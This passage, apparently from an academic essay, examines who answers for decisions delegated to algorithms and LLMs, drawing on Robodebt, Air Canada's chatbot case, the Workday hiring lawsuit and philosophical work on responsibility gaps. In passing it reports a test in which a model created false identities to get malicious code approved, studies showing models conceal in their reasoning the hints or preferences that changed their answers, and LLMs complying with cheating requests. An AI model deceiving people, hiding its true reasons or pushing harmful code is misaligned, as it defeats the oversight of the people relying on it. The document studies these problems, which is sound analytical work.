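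Raters could use LLMs to check a note's sources, and Li and colleagues suggest tools for this, such as two models that argue for and against a note. Nobody seems to have measured how many raters already consult a chatbot. Objections to the use of AI appeared in 4.8% of the written suggestions on collaborative notes, so some contributors dislike it, but this doesn't show whether the others use it.

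Raters who share a chatbot may also share its mistakes. Suppose ten raters from both camps each have a 30% chance of accepting a false note. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If they all follow the same chatbot, and it is wrong about 5% of such notes, that chance rises to 5%. Real raters are never fully independent, but the bridging algorithm treats agreement between the camps as strong evidence and cannot detect when both have consulted the same chatbot.

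## Who can answer for a delegated decision

A person refused by a machine needs someone who can explain the refusal and someone who can correct it. These are often different people, and a third may have decided what the machine was for.

| Case | Set the aim | Could see the individual case | Could change the outcome | Could explain it | Bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | The recipient, and officials if she complained | Officials and the tribunal, afterwards | Officials who knew about averaging | Recipients, then the public budget |
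| SCHUFA | The lender and SCHUFA | The lender | The lender | SCHUFA | The loan applicant |
| Child-protection hotline | The county | The call worker | The call worker, sometimes with a supervisor | The call worker, and the designers for the score | The child and the family |
| Bail scores | The court system | The judge | The judge | The judge | The defendant, or a victim |
| NaviHealth | The company | Its reviewers | Its reviewers, at some risk to their jobs | The reviewers and the company | The patient |
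| Utah, phase 1 | Doctronic and the state | The reviewing doctor, with gaps | The reviewing doctor | The doctor and Doctronic | The patient |
| Penda | The clinic | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician | The patient |
| Humanities grants | The administration and DOGE | Fox and Cavanaugh, who did not look | Fox and Cavanaugh | Fox and Cavanaugh, under oath | Grant holders |
| Coding agents | The developer | The developer and her colleague | Both | The developer, if she read the code | The software's users |
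| Tax game | The participant | The delegate | The delegate | The participant, in part | The Red Cross |
| Habermas Machine | The organisers | Members, for their own opinions | Members, by voting | Members for their votes, designers for the method | The group, especially its minority |
| Community Notes | X | Raters | Raters, through the algorithm | Anyone who studies the code and ratings | Readers of uncorrected posts |

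Every cell is filled, but rarely by the same person across a whole row. Penda's clinician comes closest to filling a whole row, because she sees the patient, chooses the treatment and can give her reasons. The roles were most divided in the case of OQ's loan, where the lender could have changed the decision but only SCHUFA could explain the score.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

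Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly answer. He reasoned as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who had control. An operator who follows it accepts responsibility for what the machine does, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
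3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, has information its operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.

It would then be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator, and there is nobody else to blame. In one of his examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, and a machine that learns by trial and error will unavoidably make some mistakes.

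Ignorance is not always an excuse, even though responsibility seems to require knowledge. Fox and Cavanaugh did not know what the grant applications said because they had not read them. A fairer test would be whether a person knew the facts or could reasonably have found them out.

Cases in which learning removed all foresight are harder to find. Robodebt's rule stayed the same, and Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct the rules of such a system. Unlike the lift, a risk score or an LLM usually learns before anyone uses it. But LLMs do have another problem that Matthias describes. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read, so its makers have to work out its behaviour from tests.

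People are often held responsible for errors even when they knew only how often the errors would happen. Matthias thinks an error rate from testing does not settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that the next result will be right. But a restaurant that knows it undercooks one chicken in nine cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which customer would fall ill. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check missed about one dangerous command in nine, so the company can expect it to miss more, though it cannot predict which ones.

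Agents that do something nobody asked for fit Matthias's argument better. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not released, created false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie adds that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular company or developer. Still, the institute runs such tests because it expects models may do dangerous things. Once it has published a result like this, a company that releases a similar model can hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable.

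Supervision was possible in most of the cases, but someone had decided to do without it or weakened it. Matthias counts expense among the reasons supervision may be impossible, but a budget is also a decision, and a court or parliament can ask whoever set it to defend it.

Utah's pilot gives Matthias's argument more support. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, and observes that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, the pilot can save doctors much time only if they eventually stop reading every renewal.

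Matthias's further claim that society cannot do without such machines is doubtful in these cases. The NEH had awarded grants for decades without ChatGPT, and Australia could have kept checking welfare files by hand, though far fewer of them.

### Blame for choosing to use the machine

One reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to use the machine can be blamed for that choice. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* treats AI's ethical failures as failures of governance, caused by people's design choices and by how they arranged accountability. Matthias accepts a little of this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

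The reply works well when the choice was careless but less well when it was reasonable. Suppose a company's automatic renewal service keeps 500 patients a year from running out of their blood pressure pills and harms two others. If there was no safer way to help the 500, the company may have been right to offer the service, and then it is hard to blame for the two injuries.

The company could still owe those two patients an explanation and compensation, because accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on anyone being at fault. For most of his paper, Matthias does not separate moral responsibility from legal liability. His argument may show that nobody is at fault for some harms, but it does not follow that the victims have nobody to sue or ask for an explanation.

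### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Software adds more contributors, such as programmers, vendors and the people who supply the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

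To a victim, the problem of many hands can look the same as a responsibility gap. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a perfect record of who knew and did what. The record would show how much each person contributed if the problem is many hands, but if there is a true gap, it would show that nobody had enough control to be responsible. In the grants case, emails and sworn testimony let the judge say who had decided and how.

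Robodebt also looks like a problem of many hands, although the investigators had most of the documents and still disagreed about what some officials believed. Better records would have helped, as would a rule requiring one named official to confirm in writing that a scheme is lawful, and neither remedy requires a new theory of responsibility.

The last person to handle a decision is often the wrong person to question about it. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the final output when people settled the important questions earlier, by choosing the system's aims and data. In the rent case, the caseworker can correct one refusal, but he did not decide that the software should treat every payment in the month as income. Santoro wants elected officials to authorise such choices before the system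 starts. His article is an opinion piece with a hypothetical city as its main example, but his argument fits NaviHealth well, where targets had largely determined patients' length of stay before a reviewer opened any file.

### Tracking and tracing

Other philosophers accept that Matthias has identified a danger but think designers can prevent it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

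Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A rent system that took the claimant's letter into account and left out the holiday payment could satisfy tracking with nobody watching. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every refusal does nothing to improve tracking.

Robodebt failed the tracking condition because the law depended on what people earned each fortnight and the software did not use those figures. It came closer to meeting the tracing condition, since some officials understood averaging well enough to hide it. The coding agent that added the holiday exception could fail both. Its code does not account for how employers pay people, and if the developer has not read it, nobody understands what it does.

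The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. ChatGPT may have responded quite well to what Fox wanted, which was a longer list of grants to cancel. The judge objected to his reasons, and a model that followed them more faithfully would have been no better. Somebody must first decide which reasons are legitimate, and in that case the answer had to come from Congress and the Constitution. The tracing condition is also weak in practice, because a company can always name a "responsible person" and send her on a course, and outsiders may find it hard to tell how much she understands.

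### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame, but if the responsible person is badly chosen, the wrong person takes it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, even though they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

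The two problems can have the same cause. An organisation that fears a responsibility gap may add a person to the process so that somebody is responsible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding human experts to chains of AI agents "merely to absorb liability". It suggests making approval require some mental effort, though too many requests could still cause approval fatigue.

One can find a crumple zone by comparing the blame a person receives with the power they had. The Detroit detective Green describes was disciplined over a false match from a system he had not chosen. McDonald's case is less clear. DOGE put his name on letters he had not written, but he headed the agency and could have objected in public.

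Utah's promise not to discipline doctors who only lend their names to prescription renewals partly protects them from being blamed for mistakes they had little control over. This is fair to the doctors, but it also removes one of the people an injured patient might have expected to hold responsible, so the company's own liability matters more.

### How much judgement a prompt gives away

A prompt to an LLM can show how much the user has delegated. *From delegation to moral abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of LLMs by how much judgement the user delegates to the model and how much control she keeps over the knowledge it draws on, rather than by industry or task. Its examples are automated grading in schools and decisions to end contracts in public administration.

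The LLM cases in the table and the debt-claim tool in Los Angeles would come out roughly like this:

| Use | Judgement given to the model | User's control over what it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants | Nearly all, since Fox did not define DEI | Little beyond a short project description |
| Debt claims | Some, within seven fixed requirements | A lot, since the tool quotes from the file |
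| Penda's second opinion | Little, since the clinician decides | Some, through the patient's record, but not over the model's medical knowledge |
| Habermas Machine | Drafting and a simulated vote | A lot, since members write the opinions |

Answers from a language model can look alike and still differ greatly in how easy they are to check. A clerk who types "Is this claim too old to enforce? Quote the date of the last payment" and one who types "Should we grant this claim?" both get a paragraph and a recommendation, but only the first can check the answer by finding a date.

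Mühlhoff concludes that LLM use is defensible only if it remains the use of a tool, which requires people to keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently and be able to justify the decision themselves. Otherwise delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication. Requiring control over knowledge seems too strict if it means being able to inspect everything that shaped an answer. Penda's clinician cannot do that with the model or with a colleague she consults. It may be enough that she can check the advice against the patient in front of her.

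### Treating an AI system like a company

If no person can fairly answer for a machine, perhaps the machine could answer for itself. Christian List considered this possibility in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People hold companies responsible even though companies are not human. In Fourie's summary of List's view, an agent is anything that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on both. A company can meet that description, and software could too.

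List does not think this makes every such system responsible, because a responsible system would also have to make moral judgements and act on them. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can do this, or if somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. The second option is available now, without settling any questions about the nature of machines.

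Philosophers have already had much of this argument about companies. Peter French argued that a company's rules for making decisions turn its members' intentions into an intention of the company's own. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a related objection to LLMs, arguing that responsibility requires an agent whose commitments mean something to it, whereas an LLM's words have meaning only for the people who read them. On his view, picking a word at random from a list of likely ones is no more a choice than rolling a die. Readers who think meaning depends only on how a system functions will not accept his premises.

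A more practical objection is that a model has nothing to lose. A company can lose money, its licence or its reputation, and its owners and managers suffer when it does. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that LLMs are not currently in that position. A court could order a company to delete a model, but the company would bear the loss.

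The law could require each system to have its own fund or insurance. Suppose a company sets up its prescribing model as a separate legal person with $50,000, and the model's mistake causes a patient $400,000 of harm. If the patient can claim only from the model, she is left $350,000 short and the company loses only the $50,000 it chose to put in. This would limit the company's liability, like the $200 cap in Doctronic's terms of service. Legal personality for AI would help victims only if the fund were large enough or the company remained liable for the rest.

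Fourie suggests separating legal from moral agency, so that a system could have legal duties without anyone believing it has a conscience. That answers Keshet but does not solve the money problem.

### The airline and its chatbot

An airline has already tried a similar argument in a small case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about flights after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline did not give that discount after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

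Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The customer, Moffatt, received about C$650 in damages.

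The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer, and Air Canada did not say what kind of system the chatbot was. This is a small-claims decision, so other courts need not follow it. The case was also easy in one respect, because the same company ran the chatbot, sold the ticket and refused the refund.

### Whether a software vendor is the employer's agent

Hiring software usually involves at least two companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that he sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

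American discrimination law applies to employers, and its definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that, on his account, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" and took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Mobley can try to show that the software put older applicants, for instance, at a disadvantage for no good reason, without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

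An agent normally works under somebody's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. For Matthias, this loss of control would suggest a responsibility gap. Chang, who supports Mobley's theory, replies that agency law requires only a right to control, even if nobody uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang would not count vendors as agents if they only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

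Workday's answer resembles SCHUFA's. It told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If the court accepts this, recruiters' power to overrule the software would protect Workday, even if they rarely used it. The agency theory would not release employers from liability, so applicants who won on it could question Workday as well as the employers.

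Explanations are already hard to get. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for bias, but the applicants cannot examine the results.

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought the main question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, could be answered with evidence common to all of them, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify wider classes for race,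 sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each employer configures the software differently, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The company also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

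That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so applicants to both groups of employers would have such stories even if the software did discriminate. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off, but Workday says the data in the case does not include applicants' ages.

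No court has decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, Workday wants her to dismiss the claims of those who joined but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Each applicant would then need evidence that the software had scored their own application, which someone with a one-line rejection email is unlikely to have.

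## Whether language models mark a turning point in algorithmic decision-making

Robodebt raised debts far faster than compliance officers had, but it used a calculation that officers already knew. To mark a turning point, language models would have to change which decisions people can hand to a machine, not only how many. An LLM that decided whether a claimant was in "exceptional hardship" might meet that test, but one that compared pay slips with an income limit would not, however fast it worked.

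### From the case officer to the system designer

Computers took decisions away from case officers long before LLMs. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this change in two Dutch public services, student grants and traffic fines. The officials who awarded grants once had wide discretion within the rules. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

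By the early 1980s, these officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

The discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. They had to turn vague legal terms into exact conditions, and each choice affected every student at once. For example, a court later rejected the way they had programmed the rules on travel expenses.

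| Type of agency | What officials do with a case | Who has most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Decide it | The case officer |
| Screen-level | Enter the data or accept the computer's proposal | Mostly the designers |
| System-level | Nothing, unless someone complains | The designers |

This worked best for laws with an if/then structure, because a law that requires an official to weigh several interests is much harder to program. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of routine legal cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

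They also warned of "digital rigidity". A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system, the fine was fixed and the law no longer allowed this. Their remedies included hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the software ignores.

### Free text and undefined aims

Suppose the city's rent scheme has a clause for "exceptional hardship". In 2002, designers automating it would have had to define hardship, perhaps as savings below €500 and a child under five. With an LLM, they can have the model apply the original wording to each claimant's letter. A claimant with €600 in savings and a dying mother might then get help that the fixed rule would refuse. The model would be exercising the case-by-case discretion that the fixed rule removed.

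The designers keep some discretion because they write the prompt. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on LLMs in decision-making and identifies 17 ways of dividing the work between a person and a model. It notes that details such as pronouns or syntax can change a model's output, and cites a study in which LLMs leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas. If that held for rent claims, "Should we grant this?" and "Should we refuse this?" could lead to opposite results for the same claimant. The company that trained the model also has some influence, because training affects what the model treats as hardship when the prompt doesn't define it.

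The best argument for a turning point is that LLMs now let agencies delegate decisions under the goal-oriented laws that Bovens and Zouridis thought hard to automate. A rule-based system cannot apply a term that nobody has defined, and a risk score needs past cases with a known outcome, but an LLM can produce a decision without either the definition or the past cases.

Whether they can delegate them well is a separate question. People have to agree on some right answers before they can calculate an error rate for "exceptional hardship" decisions. The grants prompt had the same problem. The city could ask several experienced caseworkers to decide the same 200 claims separately. If the model's decisions differed from the caseworkers' decisions much more often than those differed from one another, the model would not be ready.

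Using free text may also bring back a kind of arbitrariness that automation had reduced. Bovens and Zouridis observed that an expert system does not look out of the window to see whether a student came by car. An LLM that processes the student's letter may find the car mentioned there, and her spelling may also affect the output. In immigration decisions, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that LLMs did not show human evaluators' bias against applicants from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq, but did favour more privileged groups in other ways.

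LLMs can also take over work that people don't usually call a decision. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of sorting public replies to a consultation. Suppose 900 people write to the city about the rent scheme, and a model files 60 complaints about holiday payments under "income limit too low". Councillors then debate whether to raise the limit. They make the final decision themselves, but never learn that the scheme's software miscounts holiday pay. A tired official might have sorted the letters the same way, so one bad summary doesn't prove that the councillors lost control because of the machine.

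### Whether the stated reasons moved the answer

An LLM can give the caseworker reasons as well as a result. Reasoning models also generate working text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If this text showed what had influenced the answer, the caseworker could question the decision much as he would a colleague's.

To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, so the chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in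 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Their disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures depend on the method of classification, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A caseworker who sees only the recommendation would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

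An agent may find a hint of the user's preference in an email or the user's notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They planted evidence of the user's preference, then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Every model recorded such a decision less often when the preference came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

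If the same happened at the city, an agent might find emails in which a manager complains about the cost of rent support. It could then refuse more claims and mention only the claimants' incomes.

Factors that models don't mention also affect their decisions in tests more realistic than those with planted hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models hiring, loan and university admission decisions to make and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In two applications that differed only in religion, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. When the change in religion reversed a decision, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

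A reviewer could not detect this from one file, because either explanation sounds sensible. An auditor could detect it by submitting thousands of applications, each in two versions. She can't easily do that with a loan officer, who would tire and might remember the first version. A machine's hidden preferences may therefore be easier to measure than a person's, if somebody has access to the system and looks for them.

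The explanations still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of answers correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations provide 30% of the possible improvement (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Across 18 models, with other LLMs as the observers, explanations provided between 11% and 37%.

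However, 5–15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Some researchers also object to the hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely and then find good reasons for it. More complete testing would help, but according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

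People give misleading reasons too. The letters cancelling the humanities grants did not mention the reason DOGE had recorded in its spreadsheet. So machine-written reasons don't seem to be a turning point by themselves, but they may lead agencies to delegate decisions they would never leave to an unexplained score.

### Several steps, and no procurement

The Dutch traffic system already carried out several steps in a row, which its designers had fixed in advance. A camera photographed the number plate, staff entered the data, and a computer issued the fine and pursued payment. An agent can choose its next step based on what it has just found, so a city could tell it to "recover the overpayments" without specifying how.

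This also lets people delegate more, and approval fatigue makes the delegated work harder to supervise. Designers still decide which tools an agent may use. An agent that can draft a demand for payment but has no access to the payment system cannot take money from people's accounts the way the Australian welfare agency did.

LLMs also let people automate decisions without a large project, since an official can start by pasting a file into a chatbot. The Dutch grants agency needed about thirty years, a new law and a major reorganisation to approach full automation. Bovens and Zouridis thought this kind of change required a coalition of lawyers and system designers, supported by managers who wanted efficiency.

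That makes some safeguards easy to bypass, because they work only if people know that an agency has adopted a system. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to be able to check how designers translate laws into software, and Green wants the public to approve an algorithm before an agency adopts it.

Officials could already automate small tasks easily with a spreadsheet, but they had to define the condition for each formula. An LLM doesn't need a defined condition, so one employee can use it to delegate a whole category of judgements in an afternoon, before a lawyer has considered what the words in the prompt mean.

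### The same mistake at every employer

If many organisations use the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they use the same model and make identical errors, the chance is one in ten.

For 100,000 good candidates who each apply to all five employers, the difference looks like this:

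| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Candidates with at least one wrong rejection | 40,951 | 10,000 |
| Candidates rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases. When the errors are identical, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those people can't escape the mistake by applying elsewhere. Each employer would have a 10% error rate either way, so none could discover the problem from its own records.

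Using different LLMs would help less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

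The study also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so the 20% does not measure how many were wrongly excluded.

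Screening software shared by many employers is older than LLMs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that 156 employers screened between 2018 and 2022 with software from one company, pymetrics. The software scored applicants on how they played online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. An applicant would have needed 25 applications instead of 10 to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%.

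Many of these employers had their own pymetrics model, but their decisions were still not independent. Still, every applicant would have received a positive recommendation from at least one model if they had applied for every position. LLMs could extend the problem to many kinds of decision, because the same model can screen both CVs and rent claims.

Language models may also change who is disadvantaged in hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but differed greatly, so an applicant could do better at the next company. If employers shared the same LLMs, the disadvantage could become more uniform. It might also fall on different people, since Arcuschin and colleagues found that several models slightly favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

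It is less clear whether shared errors make applicants worse off overall. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that the number of jobs stays about the same and that the applicants everyone wants get more choice. The philosopher Kathleen Creel is more concerned about applicants who get no offers. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), she thinks they could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion without just moving it to other people.

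*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explores one possible alternative, which is to train models so that they don't all fail on the same person. An employer could also interview a few randomly chosen candidates from those its model rejected. That would give these people a chance the model had denied them, and show the employer some of the model's mistakes.

### Markets, bureaucracies and chatbots

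Shared errors are also a problem in older institutions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs to markets, bureaucracies and print. All of these condense what many people know or want into something others can use. A baker can tell from the price that wheat is scarce without knowing why. A benefit form reduces a household to a few categories. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants' letters.

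Each of these summaries leaves things out. Farrell and colleagues point to central banks that reduced the economy to a few variables and largely overlooked the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. On a smaller scale, the rent software's income field records an amount but not why the employer paid it.

Farrell and colleagues' argument for continuity is compatible with LLMs having large effects. Print and markets transformed societies, and people later developed institutions to limit the damage, such as libel law and deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues think societies will need similar institutions for LLMs, and that talk of superintelligent machines distracts from building them.

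They also deny that these models are intelligent agents. That claim has become harder to apply to current systems, which can pursue a task through many steps. The comparison with bureaucracies may still hold, because a tax office also acts, and sometimes does things that no minister wanted. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that an office consists of people who can object, resign or speak to a journalist.

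### Advice that becomes training data

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, see a larger break with the past. They focus on people who let an LLM settle personal questions, such as whether to see a doctor or accept a job. They call this delegation only if someone acts on the advice with little checking, comparison or thought of their own, and they exclude requests for background information.

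One worry is a feedback loop, in which people act on a model's advice and their behaviour becomes part of the data for the next model. Suppose caseworkers in many cities follow an LLM's advice to count one-off payments as income, and the decisions are recorded under the caseworkers' names. A later model trained on those records would learn that experienced caseworkers count such payments, although they were following the earlier model's advice.

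Filtering out machine-written text would not solve this problem, because people made those decisions. The problem therefore differs from model collapse, in which models lose information by training on other models' output. NaviHealth's discharge targets could have produced a similar loop without an LLM. A general chatbot could produce such loops in many areas of life, mostly through private conversations that researchers cannot see.

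Nobody has shown that the full loop is happening. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure what people say they do or intend to do. The evidence is better for one part of the loop. Experiments have found that generative AI can improve an individual's writing or ideas while making different people's work more alike. Personalised advice or a wider choice of models might weaken this effect. Advice from an LLM can also help people who could not afford a lawyer and might otherwise have had no advice.

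The loop could also make LLMs harder to evaluate. If the city waits ten years before comparing the model with its caseworkers, the two may agree because the caseworkers learned from the model. The 200 test claims would be more useful if caseworkers decided them before the software arrived.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole institutions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines do more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people could lose control of them even if no machine tries to take it. A company with few employees might also use its wealth to influence a government that no longer relies on taxes from wages.

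The experiments on cheating offer slight supporting evidence, because human delegates carried out far fewer requests for full cheating than the LLMs did. An institution that replaces its staff with such models loses people who might have refused.

But people often don't refuse. Australian officials kept averaging incomes after lawyers and tribunal members had objected, and DOGE's staff sent the cancellation letters. Keeping people in an institution gives them a chance to resist, but the institution's rules and incentives affect whether they do.

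The history that Farrell and colleagues describe suggests another reply. Societies have regulated powerful technologies before and could do so again, for instance by reserving certain decisions for officials whom voters can remove. They add that earlier safeguards came only from sustained effort, which is where Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most worrying. Workers could once strike and soldiers could disobey, but if governments and companies no longer need them, people may have less power to demand new safeguards.

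An agency can test whether it is still able to stop using its software, although no experiment can settle a prediction about whole societies. The city could switch off its rent software for one week a year and have caseworkers decide the claims. If they no longer know how to do this, the city cannot easily stop using the software, even if the council votes to.
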